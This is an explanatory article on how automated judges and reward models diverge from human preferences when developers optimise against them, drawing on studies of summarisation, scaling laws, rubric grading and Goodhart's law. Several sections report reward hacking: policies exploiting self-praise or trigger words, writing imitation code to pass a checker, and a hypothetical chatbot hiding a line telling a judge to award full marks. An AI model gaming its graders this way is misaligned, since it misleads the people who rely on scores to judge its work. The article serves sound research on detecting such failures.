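# How automated judges diverge from human preferences, and how human checks detect it

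## What automated judges are and how they part from human preferences

An automated judge is a system that scores or ranks an AI model's outputs in place of people. Developers of language models use judges to compare versions of a model and to provide the training signal for the next version. A judge's principals are the people whose values it should represent. These are usually a product's users, but they may also be its developer or a profession such as medicine. A judge's scores never match its principals' preferences exactly. When developers select or train a system for a high score, the score can keep rising while people like the outputs less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics that a measure stops working once people make it a target.

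Developers accept the imperfect match because human grading is slow and expensive. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but notes that they are expensive and slow and often need to be experts. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few graded by people, even though the automated grades give a slightly weaker signal.

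Training makes the pressure to use automated judges much greater, since every practice answer needs a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that grading 96,000 answers with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, takes about 14 hours on a single H100 chip. A person who needed two minutes for each answer would take 3,200 hours. Cost also pushes developers towards cheaper judges. On a sample of medical questions, grading 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which checked one criterion at a time, and $0.45 with Gemma, which checked up to three at once.

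### Three kinds of judge

A reward model learns from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe. Raters, the people who supply the labels, saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The researchers then took a language model, added an output that produces a single number, and trained it on those choices with this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

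loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, the two y's are the answers, r is the model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore the model's estimate of the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the preferred answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scored the rejected answer 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. Because the loss depends only on the gap, a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The loss measures how well the scores predict raters' choices, not how good the answers are, so if raters tend to pick the longer answer, length will raise the score.

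A large language model (LLM) judge needs no such training. A developer writes a prompt containing the question, one or more answers and some instructions, and a general-purpose LLM returns a grade or a choice. The developer can change the judge by rewriting the prompt. The drawback is that the model brings unintended biases. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) lists several that earlier studies documented, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for fluent or long answers, and for text from the judge's own model family.

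A rubric grader, normally an LLM judge, marks each criterion in a written, weighted list separately as met or not met. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues use, the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1.

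Rubrics have spread because many tasks have no single correct answer to check against. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a single holistic score can be unreliable on such tasks, and describes the usual alternative, in which a generator proposes criteria for each request and a judge applies them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces how rubrics extended reinforcement learning to areas such as creative writing. Explicit criteria are easier to inspect than a reward model's single number. But when one model writes the rubric and another applies it, people may have had no say in either step.

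### How developers push a score up

A judge's errors do little harm if developers use its scores only to measure a model, but developers normally try to raise those scores too. Researchers call the model being scored the "policy" and the score that developers try to raise the "proxy score."

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The developer draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

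Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each of hundreds or thousands of rounds, the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved with the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes it for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

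Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of that log ratio from the reward during training. This penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also kept the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores had some basis.

People can also optimise a score by hand. A developer rewrites a chatbot's instructions, reruns the tests and keeps the new wording if the score goes up. Anthropic's guide describes teams that "hill-climb" on their evaluations in this way, and Kleinkop and colleagues review software that automates the search for better wording. Trying forty prompts and shipping the top scorer is best-of-forty selection applied to prompts instead of answers.

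To learn whether a higher proxy score means better outputs, the developer needs a reference score, which is a more trusted measurement that is not used in the optimisation. Fresh human judgments are the most direct source, and collecting them for this purpose is called a human preference check. Because human labels are expensive to collect in large numbers, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its output the "gold" score. Plesner and colleagues used leading language models as "golden" verifiers, which they ranked below an ideal oracle that nobody can build. Such substitutes are cheaper, but they can make the same mistakes as the proxy. Overoptimisation occurs when a developer keeps raising the proxy score after the reference score has stopped rising.

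### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

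The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's own wording fits automated judges better. The regularity here is that people tend to like answers with high scores. Developers observe it on ordinary outputs, then apply pressure by optimising for the score, and the outputs are then no longer ordinary. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) likewise defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relationship between goal and proxy caused by optimisation, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

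### Four links between people and the score

A judge's number sits at the end of a chain:

1. what the principals value
2. what the raters say
3. what the labels or criteria record
4. what the judge scores

An invented example shows how each link can fail. Someone asks a chatbot, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I fry it for lunch?" Answer A says in two sentences to throw the rice away, because bacteria in it can leave a toxin that frying does not destroy. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs with storage tips, and says that a hot pan kills the bacteria and makes the rice safe. Answer A is right, and following answer B could make the person ill.

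The problem can start with the developer's choice of which human preference to aim for. A person may well enjoy answer B more while reading it, but wish later that they had read answer A. If the developer aims for immediate enjoyment, rating the answers more carefully won't correct that mistake.

Suppose instead that the developer wants sound advice but hires a rater who has ninety seconds and knows nothing about food safety. The rater picks B because it looks thorough. Something like this happened in an early project on summaries, where raters scored the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. To improve on that project, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions and monitored them constantly. Their raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Even trained raters vary with their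 circumstances. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their choices in one consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that a reward model will probably learn this shift.

A rater who does know about the toxin picks A, but the label records only "A over B", not the reason. Answer A is also shorter and blunter than B, so the label is equally good evidence that people like short, blunt answers. A rubric can also leave out the reason. For example, its author might award 3 points for explaining what bacteria do in rice, 2 for storage advice and 1 for a friendly tone, but forget to ask whether the advice is safe. Answer A would then earn 3 of the 6 points and score 0.5, while answer B would earn all 6 and score 1.

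Suppose the author spends 12 minutes repairing the rubric and adds a criterion, worth 5 points, that the answer tells the user to throw the rice away. Answer A rises to 8 out of 11, and B should drop to 6 out of 11. But one of B's storage tips is to throw away any rice that smells odd, and the LLM judge counts that as a match, so B gets full marks again, 11 out of 11. A reward model could go wrong at the same link for a different reason. If the longer answer won most of the comparisons in its training data, the model may give B a reward 1 higher than A's, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a rater would choose B, even though the rater who saw this pair chose A.

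The developer sees a higher score for B in every version, but the remedies have little in common. Adding raters will not supply a missing criterion, and a better rubric will not help a judge that misapplies it.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small error

Suppose a policy writes something like answer B on 3% of its attempts, and the judge always ranks such an answer first. This judge is quite good for measurement, because it is wrong on 3% of answers. If two policies both write bad answers at that rate, the error adds the same amount to both averages and doesn't change the comparison between them.

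Best-of-n sampling makes a bad answer more likely to win. With 10 draws, there is a 26% chance that at least one is a bad answer, which then wins. With 100 draws, the chance is 95%. The judge is as accurate on each answer as before, but the developer is now searching for the answers it gets wrong. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each time a bad answer wins, training raises the 3% chance of drawing one.

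Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced this process with an error of known size in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In their experiments, they added a bonus of 0.5 to an LLM judge's rubric score whenever an answer showed a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained the policy on the total and kept the score without the bonus as their reference.

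In six of eight set-ups, the proxy score kept rising while the reference score stalled or fell. On a strict test of instruction-following, the policy, a small model named Qwen3-4B, scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was artificial and the reference was itself an LLM judge, so the effects of natural errors may differ in size. When the researchers trained the policy to follow instructions, it began to exploit favoured words around step 116 and self-praise only around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise less often, so ordinary learning had already moved the policy towards the words. In the two set-ups where the scores did not diverge, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the favoured feature too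 rarely for the bonus to reinforce it.

### Random and directional error

Automated judges and people disagree for many reasons, and much of the disagreement is harmless. When two careful raters split on a pair of decent answers, for example, a judge that sides with one will disagree with the other. Disagreement is random if, among answers of equal quality, nothing about the question or the answer predicts which way it will go. It is directional if something does, such as length, a keyword, or a topic.

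Random error weakens the training signal without reversing it. If a judge flips a fifth of its verdicts at random, good answers score 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Because the flips are random, the policy cannot learn phrasing that triggers them in its favour. Selecting on a noisy score favours lucky answers as well as good ones, so the proxy score overstates the gain. In the simplest model that Gao and colleagues analyse, where noise and true quality have equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. The reference score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

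Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random and systematic errors. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Next they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation computer code that ended in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that accuracy in this experiment was 85.6% with a sound checker and 0.6% with the one that accepted "python". This can happen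 even if few answers contain the trigger word at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict this failure.

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and also concluded that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Enough random error can still make training fail. One model in their survey scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but another collapsed when 30% were flipped.

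Directional error is also harmful when the judge is too harsh. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know" for half credit. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. A strict LLM judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former capitals it had previously known. The loss was 42% with a more lenient setting of the same judge, and 4 to 5% with random rejections of equal strictness. When a judge accepted individual wrong answers, the model mostly memorised each one for its own question, and the errors did not spread in this way.

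Egashira and colleagues had found wrongful rejections fairly benign, probably because their models could still get credit for a correct sum by writing it in another format. But a question about the capital of Yugoslavia has only one right answer, and once the judge rejects it, answering "I don't know" earns the highest reward.

The rate at which a judge agrees with people combines the two kinds of error, which may be why it predicts so little. Plesner and colleagues trained models with a range of judges and found that closer agreement with their golden verifiers did not reliably identify the best judge for training. The cheap Gemma judge achieved 95% of the available improvement on average. This suggests that an inexpensive judge can work well, but the result would not reveal any bias that Gemma shares with the golden verifiers.

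An unchanged judge can also lose its agreement with people when the cases it grades change, a problem Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift. Training changes these cases by design, because it changes what the policy writes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of wrong answers that a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models wrote them. A human preference check therefore needs outputs from the current policy, since labels on older answers may measure the judge's performance on text that the policy no longer writes.

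## Summaries optimised against a learned reward model

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimised some of them very heavily against a reward model, and paid people to compare the results with human-written summaries. They used human preferences as their reference score, whereas many later experiments used a second model. Although their models were small by today's standards, the results are therefore direct evidence that people can come to dislike what a reward model scores highly.

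### Raters who rewarded copying

The project grew out of a failure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. After the model was trained on 60,000 of these choices, its summaries beat human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles.

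When optimised against a learned reward model, GPT-2 mostly learned to copy, which worried the researchers. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. In samples of 30, the researchers judged 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters had been instructed to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying.

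The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters wanted to work quickly, and that choosing whichever summary copied the source was a quick rule. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of the Reddit comparisons afterwards, a researcher and a rater picked the same summary out of four 38% of the time. Two researchers did so 61% of the time, and chance would give 25%. (The paper's main text puts the first figure at 46%, which its appendix gives as the rate between two raters.)

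The reward model had learned the raters' choices well, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted. In a human preference check with the same raters, the only sign of this would be an implausibly good result. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who had trained it. Bad labels were also hard to catch, because the researchers updated the reward model throughout training and needed each label back within about 30 minutes. They often noticed a drop in label quality only after the run had ended.

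For the 2020 project, the researchers collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. New raters practised on comparisons the researchers had already labelled, and were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, kept measuring agreement, and dismissed the weakest raters.

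The agreement rates mentioned earlier, 77% between raters and researchers and 73% between researchers, come from summaries by one of the early models. Each comparison had two options, so chance agreement was 50% and the rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019. They suggest that a trained rater could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. Over all the comparisons used to train the reward model, raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

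The new raters also preferred the opening three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, much as the old ones had. This time the researchers investigated by examining 143 comparisons, and found 20 in which the rater strongly favoured the copied opening. In 13 of those, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The news sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' choices were reasonable, so some of the preference for copying in 2019 may have been reasonable too.

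High agreement with researchers matters only if the researchers' judgment is the right standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary "according to our judgments", and OpenAI warned that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks on which groups of people disagree. In its later work on general instructions, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI kept in close contact with raters. It also brought in a second group, who had supplied no training data, to learn whether the model suited people beyond those who had trained it.

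### What happened as the pressure increased

The posts came from a public dataset of Reddit posts to which each writer had added a short summary, or TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and these served as the reference summaries. Over the whole project, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a series of reward models on them, and trained policies against those reward models.

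They controlled the strength of optimisation by changing the KL penalty. One policy, trained with a penalty coefficient of 0.10, ended at a KL divergence of 3.8, and another, trained with 0.05, reached 19. The most extreme policy whose summaries they published reached about 250. For a summary of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), a divergence of 250 means that a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Raters compared summaries from policies across this range with the reference summaries, without regard to the reward model's scores.

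Under light optimisation, the raters liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, meaning that raters tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Beyond that point, the policy's summaries scored higher than almost every human-written summary in the dataset, so the reward model had little basis for scoring them.

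One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A lightly optimised policy summarised it in two plain sentences. The overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", complained about the effect on his fitness, and ended with a profane plea to change the "policy". Its outputs followed a template that scored well on almost any post. Summaries of posts about a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a roommate who pocketed the rent used nearly the same words: someone is stubborn "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer wants help, or "halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

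The paper does not explain why this template scored so well, but its other tests suggest a possible reason. The researchers took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not normally ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the padded version the higher score about 66% of the time. About two thirds of the posts in the main dataset were about relationships, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary. The pleas that end the overoptimised policy's summaries look like an exaggerated form of the same error.

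A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, mostly avoided this mistake and scored the unpadded summary higher 75% of the time. But when it compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the small model.

The experiment with increasing optimisation pressure used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on roughly three quarters of the final data. The point at which preference began to fall is therefore specific to that model, and it might have come later with a better one. The next section covers how this point depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data.

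### The gains from stopping early

Optimising against an imperfect judge can still produce summaries that people like. The final policies stopped at divergences of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the larger policy's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the same model before reinforcement learning.

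The gains also carried over to news articles, although the policies had not been trained to summarise them. The larger policy's news summaries were about half as long as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries, but raters scored them almost as highly.

A model can beat the reference summaries without beating a good human writer. Reddit users wrote the references in passing at the end of their posts, and OpenAI says they are not of the highest possible quality. It also says its models had probably not reached human level.

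Part of the improvement also came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the limit. To estimate this effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which policy wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. They then used it to calculate what raters would choose if the lengths were equal. The larger policy's win rate against the references fell from about 70% to 65%, so most of its advantage remained.

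Raters' own taste for length explains only part of this, because the reward model exaggerated it. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to compare the versions. Overall, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured the improved version 83% of the time, and people favoured it 84% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. (An appendix gives these rates as 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the improvement made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%.

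The overall agreement rate therefore did not show that the errors leaned in one direction. A policy trained on these scores gets too little reward for cutting unnecessary words. The cap on length limited the harm here, but a chatbot usually has no such cap, and later work found that many judges favour length and other features of style.

### ROUGE, and agreement that does not last

Before reward models, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They already knew that optimising for ROUGE could make summaries worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one model only to raise ROUGE and another on a mixture of ROUGE and ordinary next-word prediction. On news articles, the first scored higher on the single-word version of ROUGE (41.2 against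 39.9), but human raters found its summaries the least readable of those they compared.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models using best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but human preference peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

They also measured how often each judge agreed with a rater about which of two summaries from the same model was better. The table compares the 6.7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

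| Judge compared with a rater | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE predicted raters' preferences weakly on the older summaries and no better than chance on the improved model's summaries. Some of that drop was not due to ROUGE itself, since raters also agreed with one another less often about the new summaries, probably because more of the pairs were close in quality. But raters and the reward model still did better than chance, and so did simply choosing the longer summary. A developer who had tested ROUGE on the older summaries would have found a weak but real signal, and would not have known that it was absent from the new ones.

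The reward model had an advantage here because its training data included people's judgements of the kind of text that optimisation produces. The researchers had kept adding labels as the policies changed, including more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by policies already optimised against the model's predecessor.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, point out that the training portion of the public version of this dataset compares 47 pairings of models or other sources, while the validation portion compares 241. They attribute their reward models' lower accuracy on the validation portion to this unfamiliar material. They also made the first open reproduction of the 2020 finding that larger models gain more from this kind of training, but used GPT-3.5 in place of human raters. Their result therefore supports the original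 finding only to the extent that GPT-3.5's judgments match people's preferences.

More recent work tries to keep the judge up to date with less labelling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes using the policy's internal activations to adapt the reward model during training, so that the policy cannot keep exploiting one fixed pattern. These activations show that the policy has changed, but not what people think of its new outputs.

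Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, instead use human ratings to forecast the benefit of optimisation before it starts. They argue that the average correlation between a judge's scores and people's ratings is not enough for this, because optimisation concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores. Their method uses outputs that have each been rated by several people to estimate how much quality initially rises with the judge's score and how the gain begins to curve as selection gets stronger. A developer with 300 rated outputs could use it to decide whether to generate 1,000 more and select among them.

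The forecasts were more accurate than simpler ones on summaries, translations and stories, but Choi and colleagues tested them only up to a KL divergence of 0.10. In a small trial with actual training, the real gain was about half the idealised one. The larger summarisation policy that people liked in 2020 had a divergence of 14, so the method could not have predicted either its success or the later collapse.

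## How the gap grows as optimisation increases

The 2020 experiment with summaries traced the rise and fall for only one reward model. To learn how the turning point depends on a reward model's size or training data, researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times, collecting thousands of new human comparisons for each run. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made this affordable by replacing the human raters with a large reward model. They then fitted formulas to the results, which gave later researchers a standard description of overoptimisation to test.

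### A reward model in the raters' place

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its 2022 work on following instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the stand-in labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set the original policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

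One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions jump around like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

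The pothole example also shows the experiment's main limitation. Most people would say the answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a large one, but not how far the large one departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to human raters.

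### Two formulas

In Gao and colleagues' formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, R is the average gold score, and the logarithm is natural.

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

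With hypothetical values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score R peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Most of the gain comes much earlier, since R is already 0.90 at 10 draws and 1.18 at 100. At 60,000 draws, R has fallen to 1.16, slightly less than at 100. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so it would rise by about a quarter between 1,400 and 60,000 draws.

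For reinforcement learning, R peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20, where R is 1.79. At a divergence of 64, R has fallen to 1.35. The formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or predicted less well.

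The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the new results well.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same damage, probably partly because some of its changes to the policy don't affect the reward. Developers therefore can't learn much about a safe divergence for one method from the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

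### What moves the peak

As the size of the proxy reward model increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The trend was regular enough for the researchers to predict the peak for a given size.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons, and training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686. Training longer on the same comparisons doesn't make up for having too few. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, with no gain in gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

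The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

The researchers found that the KL penalty, which developers commonly use to keep the policy close to the original, did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, so it affected quality much as ending the training early would. At equal divergence, it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

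A developer can also stop partway, collect fresh labels on the new policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula without running the experiment. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the illustrative case above, two rounds instead of one would raise R from 1.79 to about 3.03. This gain depends on β and not on α, so fresh labels would counter the decline but not the shortfall present from the start.

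### Four ways a judge's score comes apart from quality

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms to explain why there is a shortfall from the start and then a decline.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for luck in the scoring. Suppose an LLM judge gives the same answer 6 points on one run and 8 on the next. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers will tend to keep one whose score was raised by chance. If the judge grades that answer again, the score will probably drop.

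In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, and the model learned to score longer answers higher without limit. A policy can then raise its score by writing answers longer than any in that data, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the judge may have learned too simple a rule, or that the relationship itself may change at some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because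 behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

Length can also mislead a judge when answers are of ordinary length. Well-informed writers tend to produce answers that are both longer and better, so length correlates with quality without causing it. A policy that adds words but no information therefore raises its score without improving its answers, an effect known as causal Goodhart.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and knows how the scoring works. For example, a company that expects an LLM judge to rank its chatbot might hide a line in the chatbot's answers telling the judge to award full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that the formulas might not hold for policies that could.

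"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the α term to regressional Goodhart, which it gives as the reason the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start. It gives extremal Goodhart as the likely cause of most of the β term, and so of the gold score's decline.

### Why ordinary noise cannot make quality fall

Suppose an answer's true quality X and the judge's error Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is S = X + Z. Because X and Z have the same distribution, each is expected to contribute half of the score. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected to be the judge's error.

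If the variances differ, quality gets a share in proportion to its own variance:

E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With noise of variance 3, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 1, a quarter of the score. This fraction shrinks as noise grows but is always positive, so a higher score always implies a higher expected quality, and selecting harder never lowers expected quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since a developer can use Bayes' rule to correct for it. In this model, the correction multiplies every score by the same fraction, so it corrects the forecast of the gain without changing which answer scores highest.

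The gold score did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. The result also supports an objection in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, that the regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about. Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, whereas this kind of noise only makes the gains smaller than expected.

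### How rare, large errors can

Errors unrelated to quality can still make quality fall if they have a different distribution. The next example keeps the same normal distributions but adds a glitch that gives one answer in 10,000 an extra 10 points, regardless of its quality. With this invented judge, best-of-n sampling gives roughly the following results.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
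|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.1 |

With 10,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer gets the bonus, and such an answer nearly always wins. If only one gets it, the winner is on average no better than an answer picked at random.

If a judge's errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Past some point, a very high score is more likely to reflect a large error than a good answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores returns expected quality to its starting level.

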